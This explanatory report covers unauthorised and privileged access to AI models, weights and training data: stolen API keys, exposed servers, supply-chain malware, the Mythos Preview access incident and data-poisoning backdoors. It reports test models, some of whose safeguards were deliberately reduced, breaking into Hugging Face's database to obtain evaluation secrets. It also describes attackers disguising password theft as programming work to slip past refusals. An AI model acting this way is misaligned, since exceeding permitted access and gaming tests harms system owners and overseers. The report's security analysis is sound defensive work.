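# Unauthorised and Privileged Access to AI Models and Training Data

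## What an AI system is made of, who can reach it and what it is for

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may read, change or run which parts of a system. It has more to cover in an AI system than in ordinary software, because much of an AI system's behaviour comes from data. Programmers write the rules of a payroll program themselves, whereas a machine-learning model gets its rules from examples. A training program works through the examples and adjusts a large set of numbers until the model's outputs fit them. Anyone who can alter the examples, the training program or the numbers can therefore alter the finished system's behaviour, and anyone who can copy the numbers has most of what they need to run the system elsewhere.

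*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates predictive AI from generative AI. A bank may well run both. Its fraud-detection model is predictive, taking in a payment and returning a score. Its customer-service chatbot is generative and runs on a large language model, which has learned to produce text from a large amount of existing text.

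### The parts

Training data are the examples a model learns from. The fraud model learns from past payments, each labelled "honest" or "fraudulent" by an analyst or through a customer's complaint. Google's *SAIF risk map components*, part of its Secure AI Framework, distinguishes the original sources, the cleaning and labelling, and the final curated set. A person can interfere at each of these stages.

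Training code turns the data into a model. Some of this code is the bank's own, and some comes from frameworks that other people wrote. Running the finished model generally requires the framework code too, so a change to that code can affect the model long after training.

Weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. They are stored in files, which people can copy or overwrite like any others. Google says attacks on weights could be as damaging as attacks on the code of traditional software.

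Test sets hold cases left out of the model's training. The owner uses them to measure how well the model performs, both before deploying it and after every update.

Unlike the fraud model, the chatbot has a system prompt and a way to look up documents. The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions, such as to discuss only the bank's own products, which the language model receives before any user's message. When a customer asks a question, software searches stored files, such as the current fee list, and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. A new fee list changes the chatbot's answers at once, without any change to the model's weights.

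Users reach the model through the service, which loads the weights, accepts requests and returns outputs. The service also holds settings, such as the score above which the bank stops a payment. Logs record who did what and when, and often the text of the requests. For that reason Google's *Controls*, a companion list of protective measures, counts prompts and logs as user data.

Some owners hold only part of this. Many businesses rent a model from a supplier and send it requests over the internet, so the weights and the people who have access to them stay with the supplier. Google notes that a business that stores and runs a model itself takes on the same storage and serving risks as the company that made the model.

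*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the American research organisation MITRE, divides the system differently, into four elements: environment, platform, model and data. It defines the data element as data for training and tuning, which leaves out documents that a chatbot looks up while running. Google's component list also has no separate entry for those documents, or for the system prompt. A business could therefore secure everything on such a list and still leave the documents and the system prompt unprotected, even though they are the easiest parts of its chatbot to edit.

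### Access, insiders and outsiders

Unauthorised access means reaching or using a part of the system without permission, or beyond the permission given. NIST's glossary entry for *unauthorized access* has two definitions, one about gaining access without permission and the other covering "any access that violates the stated security policy". For example, a bank employee who is allowed to open customers' payment records for fraud inquiries might open a neighbour's out of curiosity. He had permission to enter the database, so the narrower definition arguably doesn't cover what he did. The broader one does, provided that the bank has a written policy forbidding it.

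Privileged access means rights to change, copy or administer parts of the system that ordinary users cannot touch. NIST defines a *privileged user* as someone authorised, "and therefore, trusted", to perform security-relevant functions that ordinary users may not perform. That definition can be too narrow for an AI system. A data scientist who can download the weights of a bank's fraud model may have no security duties, yet she can take a file that is valuable to the bank. The Australian government's cyber-security site has a glossary entry for *privileged user accounts* that also includes people with limited privileges who can still bypass some of a system's controls. An analyst who can exempt a customer from fraud checks fits that description. KPMG's risk and controls matrix brought privileged access to AI to auditors' attention as early as 2018.

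An insider is someone with legitimate access, such as an employee, a contractor or a supplier's worker. An outsider is someone with no access from the owner, or only an ordinary customer's. Until May 2023, NPSA, the British government's authority on personnel security, defined an insider more narrowly, as a person who exploits legitimate access for unauthorised purposes or intends to. It dropped that condition on the grounds that people who mean no harm can also cause it, and now uses "insider threat" for those who intend harm or are likely to cause it. NIST's *insider* entry still includes both senses. The newer definition is more useful because an organisation has to decide whom to give access before it knows who will abuse it.

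One person can therefore be both authorised and a threat. The bank granted access for a purpose, but its software enforces only which actions each account may take. When a fraud analyst changes a label from "fraudulent" to "honest", the database checks whether her account may edit labels. It cannot check whether she is correcting a mistake or clearing a friend's payments, because the two edits are identical. The same is true when an engineer installs new weights, and he may do as much harm by loading the wrong file by mistake as by loading a doctored one. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), covers carelessness and accidents as well as malice. It also includes employees who collude with outsiders and contractors with partial access.

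Former staff and programs are borderline cases. CISA and NPSA both count former staff as insiders because they keep their knowledge of the organisation after they leave. They also keep their access if their accounts still work. Programs hold accounts too, and NIST's draft outline of security controls for predictive AI (2026) applies access limits to people, services, training pipelines and AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks).

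### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists sort harm by the property it damages. Confidentiality means that only permitted people can read or copy something. Integrity means that nobody has altered the data, weights or instructions without approval. Availability means that users can get timely and reliable service. NIST is drafting sets of controls, titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, to protect these properties for AI components such as training data, test data, weights and configuration settings. The project had "AI" in its name until October 2026, when NIST changed it to follow an executive order on terminology. Its older documents keep the old name.

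The AI literature uses "integrity" more loosely. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as any deliberate interference that makes a system "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce what the attacker wants. This includes a fraudster who alters nothing inside the bank but shapes his payment so that the model misjudges it. In the stricter sense the model's integrity is intact, because its weights have not changed, and a check for altered weights will not detect the attack.

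### What it means to meet an objective

An objective is what the owner built or bought the system to do, stated so that anyone can check whether the system does it. "Catch 90% of frauds while wrongly stopping no more than 1% of honest payments" is an objective, but "reduce fraud" is too vague to check.

Suppose the bank handles a million payments in a month, of which 1,000 are frauds. To meet the target, the model must stop at least 900 of the frauds and no more than 9,990 of the 999,000 honest payments. A model exactly on target stops 10,890 payments, and only about one in twelve of them is a fraud. The objective needs both numbers because a model could meet the first by stopping every payment, or the second by stopping none. A model that stopped none would also be right about 99.9% of payments, so accuracy alone is a poor objective here.

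Access can defeat this objective in three ways.

The most obvious harm is that the system misses its target. Someone might corrupt enough labels that the next version of the model catches 700 frauds instead of 900, or take the service offline so that it catches none. If an administrator raises the score at which the bank stops a payment, more frauds get through even though the data and weights are unchanged. NIST warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a predictive model's behaviour. The bank will eventually notice a missed target because its losses rise, but it may not know the cause. A falling catch rate is a reason to look for tampering but doesn't prove it, because fraudsters also change their habits and engineers make honest mistakes.

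A selective failure, in which the model meets its overall target but misses one attacker's payments, is harder to see. Suppose a gang is behind 20 of the month's 1,000 frauds and has arranged for the model to let all 20 through. If the model catches 902 of the other 980, its overall rate is 90.2%, and the monthly report shows no problem. The target can also hide large losses, because it counts payments and ignores their size. If the gang's 20 payments are worth £50,000 each and the 78 other missed frauds £200 each, the gang takes £1 million and everyone else together takes £15,600.

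Watching the average more closely would not help much either. Suppose the model used to catch 900 of 1,000 frauds a month, including 18 of the gang's 20, and now catches 882. If each fraud has an independent 90% chance of detection, the monthly count varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 9.5. A fall of 18 is less than two standard deviations, so a bank could easily put it down to a bad month. The bank can tighten the objective by setting a minimum catch rate for each type of card, each region and each size of payment, but that works only if the gang's payments happen to fall into a group that the bank measures.

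The last way is a leak, in which a rival or a criminal gets a copy of the model. The bank's own model still works perfectly, so every figure in the monthly report stays the same. A rival bank saves the years of work that went into the model, and the first bank loses whatever advantage it had paid for. A leak to a criminal is more dangerous, because the criminal can test the copy in private to find out what the model lets through. The leak can then turn into a selective failure later. NIST warns that stolen information about a model can lead to attacks that "subvert the ability of the model to meet objectives". Customers may lose as well if the model was exposed to sensitive information about them. Kressel and colleagues argue that once such exposure has changed a model, its owner must assume that the information is now part of the model and protect it accordingly.

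A model that has leaked still catches its 90%, so it still meets the objective as worded above, which is a flaw in the wording. If the bank needs to be the only one with the model, it should add that to the objective and find a way to check it, because no measure of performance will show that the model has leaked.

The chatbot needs the same treatment, although its objective is harder to define. The bank might require the chatbot to match the published list in 95% of its answers about fees and never to disclose one customer's balance to another. With a vaguer aim, such as "be helpful", the bank could not tell whether an edit to the system prompt had done any damage.

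### Who can do what

The usual holders of access vary with the size of the business. In a small firm one administrator may appear in every row below.

| Part | Who normally has access | What they could do with it | Failure that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Data engineers, labelling staff, data suppliers; customers indirectly, when their payments become new examples | Add, remove or relabel examples; copy customers' records | Missed target or selective failure; leak of the data |
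| Training code | Machine-learning engineers; outside maintainers of frameworks | Change what the model learns, or how it runs afterwards | Missed target or selective failure |
| Weights | Engineers who train and install models; storage and cloud administrators; the supplier's staff if the bank rents the model | Edit or replace the files; copy them | Any of the three |
| System prompt | Chatbot developers, sometimes product or marketing staff | Remove a rule, or add one that favours certain users or products; copy the text | Missed target or selective failure; leak of the instructions |
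| Documents looked up at run time | Staff who maintain the files; outside authors if the system reads web pages or incoming mail | Insert false or misleading passages; copy internal files | Missed target or selective failure; leak of the documents |
| Test sets | Evaluation staff, machine-learning engineers, outside auditors | Swap hard cases for easy ones; slip the test cases into the training data so that scores rise | A missed target or selective failure that nobody sees |
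| Logs | Operations, security and support staff; the supplier | Delete or alter records; read customers' requests | Any of the three goes unnoticed; leak of customers' data |
| Service | Customers and staff as users; administrators | Users can probe the model or overload it; administrators can change settings, swap the model or switch it off | Missed target or selective failure; leak if a user reconstructs the model from its answers |

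Test sets and logs differ from the other rows because altering them affects what the bank can find out, rather than any decision about a payment. A modest intrusion elsewhere can then go unnoticed for months. The Australian definition of a privileged account includes the power to modify event logs, and an administrator who has both that power and access to the weights can change the weights and then delete the record.

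The row for training data shows that an outsider may need little access. Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities that an attacker of predictive AI might have: control of the training data, the labels, the model, the source code and the data the model receives in use, and the ability to query the model. Ordinary bank customers have some of these capabilities as soon as they open an account. Each payment they make is a query to the bank's fraud model, and they choose many of the payment's details. If the bank retrains the model on recent payments, the payment also becomes a training example.

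## How outsiders gain access

An outsider who wants more than an ordinary customer's access seldom has to defeat the model itself. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), the team at Google that tracks hackers, wrote in May 2026 that the most advanced models "remain highly resilient to direct compromise". It said attackers were targeting the software around the models, mostly with methods older than the models themselves. Google sells such models and has reason to praise their resilience, but the year's best-known incidents support its claim. In nearly all of them, somebody had left a key or a server exposed, or had trusted a supplier who did.

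### Stolen keys and the resale trade

A business that rents a model identifies itself with an API key, a string of characters that its software sends to the supplier with every request. Anyone who sends the key gets the same service. The supplier treats a thief's requests as ordinary use and bills the customer, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026), a Polish account of a Google briefing. The security company Sysdig named the practice "LLMjacking" in May 2024.

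The bills can be very large. GTIG and Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, published *The Rise of LLMJacking* on 2 November 2026. Mandiant had handled several cases that year, at companies in finance, retail, technology and transport. Some victims' bills grew by more than $100,000 in a single day, and the worst reached $1 million before the attackers lost access, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026). Companies call Mandiant when something has gone badly wrong, so these figures are a poor guide to the typical loss. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026) describes a software architect who opened his bill in April and found $25,000 of usage he had never authorised.

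Some thieves collect keys that developers have left in public code on GitHub. One group tested the keys it found with requests too small to set off the victims' alarms. GTIG found that attackers more often stole a credential for the victim's whole cloud account, which gave them access to much more than one model. In several of Mandiant's cases, the intruders switched on AI services that had been off in the victim's account, so even a company that thinks it has no AI to protect can be billed for the attackers' use.

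Criminals also use infostealers, programs that copy saved logins from an infected computer. Google found that some of these now look for the settings files of AI coding assistants, which may contain keys in plain text, according to SecurityBrief US. Others take session tokens, the records that keep a user signed in. A thief with a working token needs neither the password nor the second login check. Okta counted the tokens in a collection of data stolen from 5,871 machines and released on the messaging service Telegram on 2 August 2026. It found 561 for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, of which 164 had not expired. Providers can cancel tokens early, so at most 164 could have worked. Okta also found 9,213 unexpired Google tokens, but Google has one sign-in for all its services, so many of those users may never have used its AI.

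A key can also become dangerous without anyone stealing it. The Hacker News (2026) reported in February that thousands of public Google Cloud keys could access Gemini, Google's language model. A key on a public web page does little harm while it only gives access to a service such as maps, but it can do much more once Gemini is enabled in the same project. One Reddit user claimed that such a key had led to $82,314.44 in charges in two days, compared with a usual $180 a month. At the time, nobody knew whether criminals had exploited the weakness more widely. Google said it had begun to detect and block attempts to access Gemini with leaked keys.

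Many thieves have no use for the models and sell the access instead. GTIG saw one group break into companies while another ran an "LLM mixer", a service that pools stolen access and resells it to subscribers. One mixer, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. A criminal who supplied it with keys made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, costing the victim nearly $1 million. Jet Night would have to sell about 16,000 monthly subscriptions to pay that one bill, so GTIG is probably right that the service can only profit by using stolen keys.

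Other sellers charge even less. LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site, reports that Google's researchers found access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on sale at discounts of up to 97%. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider blocks the account. Even so, Google found that average prices for AI accounts on criminal markets more than doubled during 2026, so demand seems to be growing faster than supply. Company accounts sell for much more than private ones. Jamie Collier, an adviser at GTIG, said at the briefing that his team had seen only a few such incidents at the start of the year.

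A low price doesn't prove that access was stolen. Okta's researchers looked at a service called Poison Claude, which advertised that its discount came from free credits, such as the $100 that Amazon's cloud business offers new users of its AI service. GTIG likewise describes tools that automatically open and cancel trial accounts, or combine many accounts behind a single address. Such schemes harm the provider rather than another customer. People who want to imitate a model also use fraudulent accounts. Buyers take a risk too, because the operator can read every prompt they send, according to The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026).

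Suppose a thief gets the key to the bank's chatbot. The chatbot still matches the published fee list in 95% of its answers, so it meets its objective, and the monthly report on its accuracy looks normal. The chatbot stops working when the thief uses up the bank's quota, or when the bank cancels the key and has not yet replaced it. GTIG describes an attacker who drained a company's quotas by routing its AI access to paying customers of a resale service. The bank could add a spending limit to its objective, such as "answer customers' questions for no more than £300 a day". It would then notice the theft within a day rather than when the invoice came.

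The bill may also be the first sign of a wider break-in. In one intrusion, the attackers then searched the victim's data warehouse for administrators' passwords and sensitive records. Other attackers created their own accounts and disguised one as an internal tool for reducing bills. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes extortion cases from the second quarter of that year in which attackers took companies' own models, source code and prompts. One group stole drug research and a model from a healthcare company and threatened to publish both.

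### Model servers without a login

A business that runs a model on its own machines doesn't need a supplier's access key, which could be stolen, but it still has to protect its server. Ollama is a program that lets people run language models on their own computers. Sysdig cites independent researchers who counted roughly 175,000 servers running Ollama, in more than 130 countries, that were open to the public internet. Many of these machines may belong to hobbyists and hold nothing worth stealing except computing power, which criminals can use to avoid paying for their own.

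Outsiders often gain access because of a default setting. *We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services* (The Hacker News, 2026), by staff of the security company Intruder, reports that many owners had kept their AI software's default settings, which often don't require a login. One chatbot showed visitors a user's entire conversation history. Intruder also found more than 90 exposed installations of platforms for building chatbots and agents, in sectors including government, marketing and finance. A stranger could have changed the prompts and workflows on these platforms.

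A stranger could use such a server to cause all three kinds of failure, a leak by reading the open histories and the other two by editing the prompts. However, Intruder sells security scanning, and it found only that such edits were possible, not that anyone had made them.

Researchers set up decoys to gather evidence that attackers look for these servers. In 2026, the security company Symantec ran one that posed as an unprotected AI service. It logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, according to Markovic (2026) in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*. Most of the requests were attempts to find out which models the server offered, test stolen keys or find exposed configuration files, which often contain passwords. The total covers the period from the decoy's set-up to Symantec's report of 21 October, according to Infosecurity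 Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*.

Symantec's figure of 127,000 includes more than attacks on AI, because any machine on the internet receives a steady stream of automated probes. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes another researcher's decoy, which Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, found within three hours. The decoy received more than 113,000 requests in the following month, of which 23%, or about 26,000, related to AI. If Symantec's traffic was similar, most of it would have reached any server, whether or not it appeared to run AI. The speed of discovery is more worrying than the volume, since an engineer who opens a server for an afternoon's test may leave it open long enough to be found.

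Some people who search for open servers supply the resale trade. Pillar Security, another security company, recorded 35,000 attack sessions on its decoys between December 2025 and January 2026 and traced them to an operation that resold access. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that one set of machines scanned for open servers and a second tested which of them worked. A marketplace called silver.inc then sold access to more than 30 providers' models at 40% to 60% off.

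Someone mistook Symantec's decoy for a working model and sent it the entire prompt of an AI agent, along with about 74 tools. The prompt told the model to scan for new targets, steal databases and passwords, and install programs that mine cryptocurrency, for up to 100,000 steps and without asking a human. To get past the refusals that developers train into commercial models, the operators described password theft as ordinary programming work. If the decoy had been a real hijacked server, its owner would have paid for the planning of attacks on other people, while the operators stayed anonymous and out of reach of a provider's account bans.

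Symantec's decoy recorded the prompt without carrying it out, so it is good evidence of what the operators intended but not of what they achieved. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* notes that Symantec does not say how many attackers there were or whether they had any victims. Sysdig had seen another attacker use the same idea on 12 June, running an automated hacking tool on somebody else's exposed model.

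### Software packages and model files

A company that guards its keys and servers well can still install software containing an attacker's code, because hardly any business writes all the software its AI systems run on. Many use LiteLLM, a free gateway program that passes requests to models from different suppliers. It needs the keys for all of these models, which makes it an obvious target.

In late March 2026, a criminal group known as TeamPCP claimed responsibility for compromising LiteLLM and several other widely used programs. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) found that the group had used tampered packages on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software, and had submitted malicious changes to the programs' code. The group added a hidden component that stole passwords and cloud keys from the machines on which victims built their own software. The altered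 code ran on those machines with the same permissions as the genuine version. The group then made money through partnerships with extortion gangs. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that it also sells stolen credentials for AI tools to other criminals.

According to Google's September report, which SiliconANGLE summarises, TeamPCP has since published doctored copies of the programs that connect models to outside tools and put malicious code into projects that AI coding assistants copy. Some of its malware contains extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons. Google thinks the group included them so that AI-based security scanners would refuse to read the file and miss the harmful code underneath.

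Add-ons for AI agents carry the same danger. OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own computers, with wide access to files and programs, and extend with packages called skills. In early February 2026, VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, reported that some skills ran hidden commands. Every skill a user installed could use the access the user had given the agent. OpenClaw now has VirusTotal scan each skill on its public marketplace, and it blocks or flags suspicious ones. GTIG warns that malicious skills are hard to tell from legitimate ones.

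A downloaded model can be dangerous in a similar way, because some file formats can hold program instructions as well as weights. For years programmers commonly saved models in pickle, a general-purpose Python format. A pickle file can run code as soon as a program loads it, with the same rights as the person who opened the file. If a data scientist at the bank opened one, those rights might include reading every customer's payments. A newer format, safetensors, avoids this problem by storing only the weights and a plain description of them. It does not protect against weights that somebody has trained to misbehave. Nor does a digital signature, which shows only who published the file and that nobody has changed it since.

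These attacks don't have to affect the system's performance. A gateway can keep passing requests correctly while a hidden component copies the keys, and a booby-trapped fraud-detection model may catch fraud as well as advertised. Testing a component's output is therefore a poor way to find out whether it is safe to install.

### Mercor and Claude Mythos Preview

The LiteLLM compromise led to a breach at Mercor, a firm that recruits people whose feedback AI companies use to train their models. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that Lapsus$, a different group from TeamPCP, carried out the breach and had chosen Mercor deliberately. This fits Google's finding that TeamPCP works with extortion gangs.

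The thieves allegedly took about four terabytes of data. The clearest victims were Mercor's job candidates, whose profiles and personal information were stolen, and Mercor now faces several class actions. But Mercor also handles data for companies that make models. That data can show a rival what a developer is trying to teach its next model and how. Meta paused its contracts with Mercor after the breach, which shows only that it was worried. Tom's Hardware does not name any company whose training data the thieves took. Any client whose data was stolen suffered a leak, but its models would work as before, and it may never have heard of the program that let the thieves in.

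Some of the stolen information may have helped other people reach Claude Mythos Preview, one of the most restricted models of the year. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and described it as better than earlier models at finding weaknesses in software. It had found one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Mozilla said it had used the model to find and fix 271 weaknesses in its Firefox browser. Because attackers could also use the model to find weaknesses, Anthropic gave access to only about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so that they could strengthen their security before a wider release.

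Bloomberg then reported that a handful of people in a private Discord chat group had been using the model since the day it was announced. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) summarises the Bloomberg report in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and so already had some access to the company's systems. The group guessed the model's location on the network from details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had obtained from Mercor. The guess would presumably have been of little use without that member's access. In this report's terms, the contractor's worker was an insider who exceeded the permission given, and the other members were outsiders who gained access through that worker.

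Anthropic confirmed to Bloomberg only that it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" to the model through a supplier's environment. Everything else comes from Bloomberg's reporting, including the contractor, the Mercor connection, the timing, and the claims that the group still had access and had not used the model for attacks. Tom's Hardware presents much of this as fact and adds that the group kept to simple tasks, such as making websites, to avoid Anthropic's notice. But its article also draws on Bloomberg, so its agreement with Quiroz-Gutierrez is not independent confirmation.

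If the group did behave like that, searching the model's logs for hacking requests would have found nothing, but checking who was using the model, and through whose account, would have been more likely to reveal the group.

Both articles describe people sending requests to a model that stayed on its owner's or a supplier's machines, although the headlines called this a leak. This is less serious than a theft of the weights, because Anthropic could end the group's access by closing an account but could not recall a stolen file. Still, the release was meant to keep the model among approved defenders, and it failed to do so, on the first day if Bloomberg's timing is right.

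David Lindner, chief information security officer at the security company Contrast Security, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. Even a small risk per person adds up across a group that large. If 2,000 people can use a model and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting somebody else in, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. Lindner also said that China must already have the model, but his only evidence was how easily this group got in. That is a good reason to think a state could have done the same, but it doesn't show that one did.

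### AI agents that break into other systems

AI agents can be outsiders too, when they enter a system without its owner's permission. Deciding which accounts and permissions an agent should have is part of limiting privileged access. Criminals already use agents to break into systems. Google's September report describes an attacker who set up several agents inside a victim's cloud account and compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours, although Google had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack in use. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, agents attacked the company without anyone having told them to.

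OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of cyber-security tasks from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, with some of the models' usual safeguards deliberately reduced. OpenAI said the models targeted the database of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people publish and download models and datasets, to get secret information they could use in the evaluation, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

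The agents also reached other companies' systems through an unprotected server and publicly exposed credentials, both of which criminals look for too. The server was a test environment on the cloud platform Modal, which a Modal customer had set up so that anyone on the internet could run code in it. Hugging Face said the agents used it as a base "for the entire campaign". Modal's chief technology officer said the platform itself was not compromised. OpenAI also found a few cases in which the models had used account credentials that were publicly exposed on other services. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data.

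By late July OpenAI had found no other activity of comparable severity or scale. If a system gets secret information about a test, such as the answers or how the scorer works, its result is no longer valid.

A small calculation shows how badly. Suppose that a test has 200 tasks and that a model can honestly solve 60% of them. If it learns how to satisfy the scorer on 100 of the tasks, it passes all of those, and it solves 60 of the other 100 by its own ability. Its score is 160 out of 200, or 80%. In general, if *p* is the share of tasks that the model can really solve and *q* is the share on which it can satisfy the scorer without solving them, and if those tasks are neither easier nor harder than the rest, the score is

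*s* = *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*

The tester sees only *s* and wants to know *p*, which is (*s* − *q*) / (1 − *q*). With a score of 80%, *p* is 80% if *q* is zero, 60% if *q* is 50%, and 0% if *q* is 80%. A tester who doesn't know *q* knows only that the model's real ability is between 0% and 80%.

This applies to the bank as much as to OpenAI. If the engineers who train the fraud model can see the test cases, a score of 90% is no longer evidence that the model will catch 90% of new frauds.

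OpenAI did learn something about its models from the incident, since they had broken into a real company's systems, an ability that a cyber-security test is supposed to detect. But the incident didn't produce a score that anyone could use to compare one model with another or with a limit set in advance. Repeating the test might not help either. If copies of the scoring material survive, or if descriptions of it enter the training data of later models, those models' results will be open to the same doubt, and the only sure remedy is to write new tasks.

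## Changing the training data or training code

Poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker doesn't need access to the finished model, because the owner's training code builds the behaviour into the weights. Someone who can edit the training code can get the same result without changing any data, although far fewer people have that access.

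### How a few examples can matter

Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps. At each step, the program runs some examples through the model, measures how far the outputs are from the recorded answers, and changes the weights to reduce the error slightly. It treats every recorded answer as correct, so if somebody has relabelled a fraudulent payment as honest, the program adjusts the weights to give similar payments a lower fraud score.

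The harm from altering training examples depends on how many genuine examples contradict the altered ones. Suppose a bank's fraud model learned from a million payments, of which only 50 were large transfers to accounts opened the same day. Fifteen of the 50 were frauds, so the model gives such a transfer a score of 30%, and the bank stops every payment that scores 25% or more. An employee who relabels three of those frauds as honest, out of a million labels, lowers the score to 12 in 50, or 24%, and the bank now lets all such transfers through. If 40 of the 50 had been frauds, he would have had to relabel 28 of them. A real model also learns from payments that are merely similar, so its scores wouldn't match these fractions exactly, but decisions on rare cases close to a threshold would still be the easiest to change.

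Large language models learn from text in much the same way. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in documents that come mostly from the public web. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more likely. Later stages, together called post-training, use smaller, more carefully chosen sets of examples to turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests.

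A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. One reason it needs so little data is probably that the trigger can be a made-up phrase found in no genuine document, so the poisoned documents alone determine how the model responds to it. By contrast, to teach a model a false claim about a well-known subject, an attacker has to counteract thousands of true ones.

### What each kind of damage requires

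*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, distinguishes poisoning that lowers a model's overall performance from backdoors, which leave its normal accuracy intact. An attacker may also want to plant one false claim in a model, for instance that a vaccine is dangerous. This needs no trigger, so anyone who asks about the vaccine may get the wrong answer, while answers about everything else stay the same.

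Lowering a model's overall performance usually requires the most access. To reduce the bank's catch rate from 90% to 70%, an attacker would have to corrupt labels across the whole dataset, which requires write access to it or control over a firm that supplies the labels. An outsider could hardly do this to a large language model, because their pages would be a tiny part of its training data. This damage is also the easiest to notice, because testing the model on a clean test set will reveal it.

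An attacker may be able to plant a false belief or a backdoor in a model without any access to the company that trains it. Some training sets are distributed as lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the content separately. Anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can change what later users download. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images, for about $60.

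Post-training data are harder for a stranger to reach, but companies often get them from outside contractors. Thieves broke into one such contractor, Mercor, and copied data. Someone with the same access could have poisoned its clients' models by altering its workers' feedback. There is no sign that anyone did, and researchers have studied this route much less than poisoning through the public web.

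Planting a false document for a chatbot to look up while it runs is a separate attack, which leaves the weights unchanged.

### From a web comment to a training set

Text on a public page doesn't automatically become training data, because developers discard most of what they collect. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment on someone else's web page would end up in training data. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced the genuine comments with their own text in saved copies of the pages, to avoid altering real websites.

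The software that extracts plain text from web pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Of the pages that were left, 5.5% passed the filters for format, language and quality behind Dolma 3, an openly published training set. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training set. A program that posts comments automatically could do this, though nobody would do it by hand. The estimated rate may be too high, because many websites block such programs in ways that a saved copy doesn't show. Other developers may also filter their data more or less strictly.

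Plausible false claims are harder to remove from training data than obvious oddities. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tried this, it removed both gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of the planted false claims. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove comments or filter them separately from the main text, and compare copies of a page from different dates to see what strangers have added. Website owners can help by requiring a login to post.

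An attacker can poison training data without unauthorised access in the usual sense, by posting malicious content on a page open to the public that the developer then chooses to collect. Passwords and permissions inside the company don't prevent this, because the company itself adds the content to its training data.

### The 250-document study

Researchers used to describe the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. If an attack needs a fixed percentage, large models are fairly safe because their training sets are so big. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

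In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the percentage of the training data that is poisoned. The study was by Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The team trained models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for making good use of a given amount of computing, so the smallest had 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion. The team also trained the two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount.

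Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. With three repetitions of every combination, this came to 72 models.

The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after a certain phrase and write normally otherwise. To measure gibberish, the team used perplexity, which is a number for how unpredictable a text is. If *p* is the probability of each token given the text before it, perplexity is

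exp(−average of ln *p*)

If a model assigns every token in a text a probability of one in 50, the text has a perplexity of 50. The team counted the backdoor as working if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 for every size of model. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. For the largest model the share of the training data was

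420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

That is about one token in 620,000. The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's data, a share about 22 times as large, yet the backdoor worked about equally well. Souly and colleagues think large models make up for the dilution by learning more from each example.

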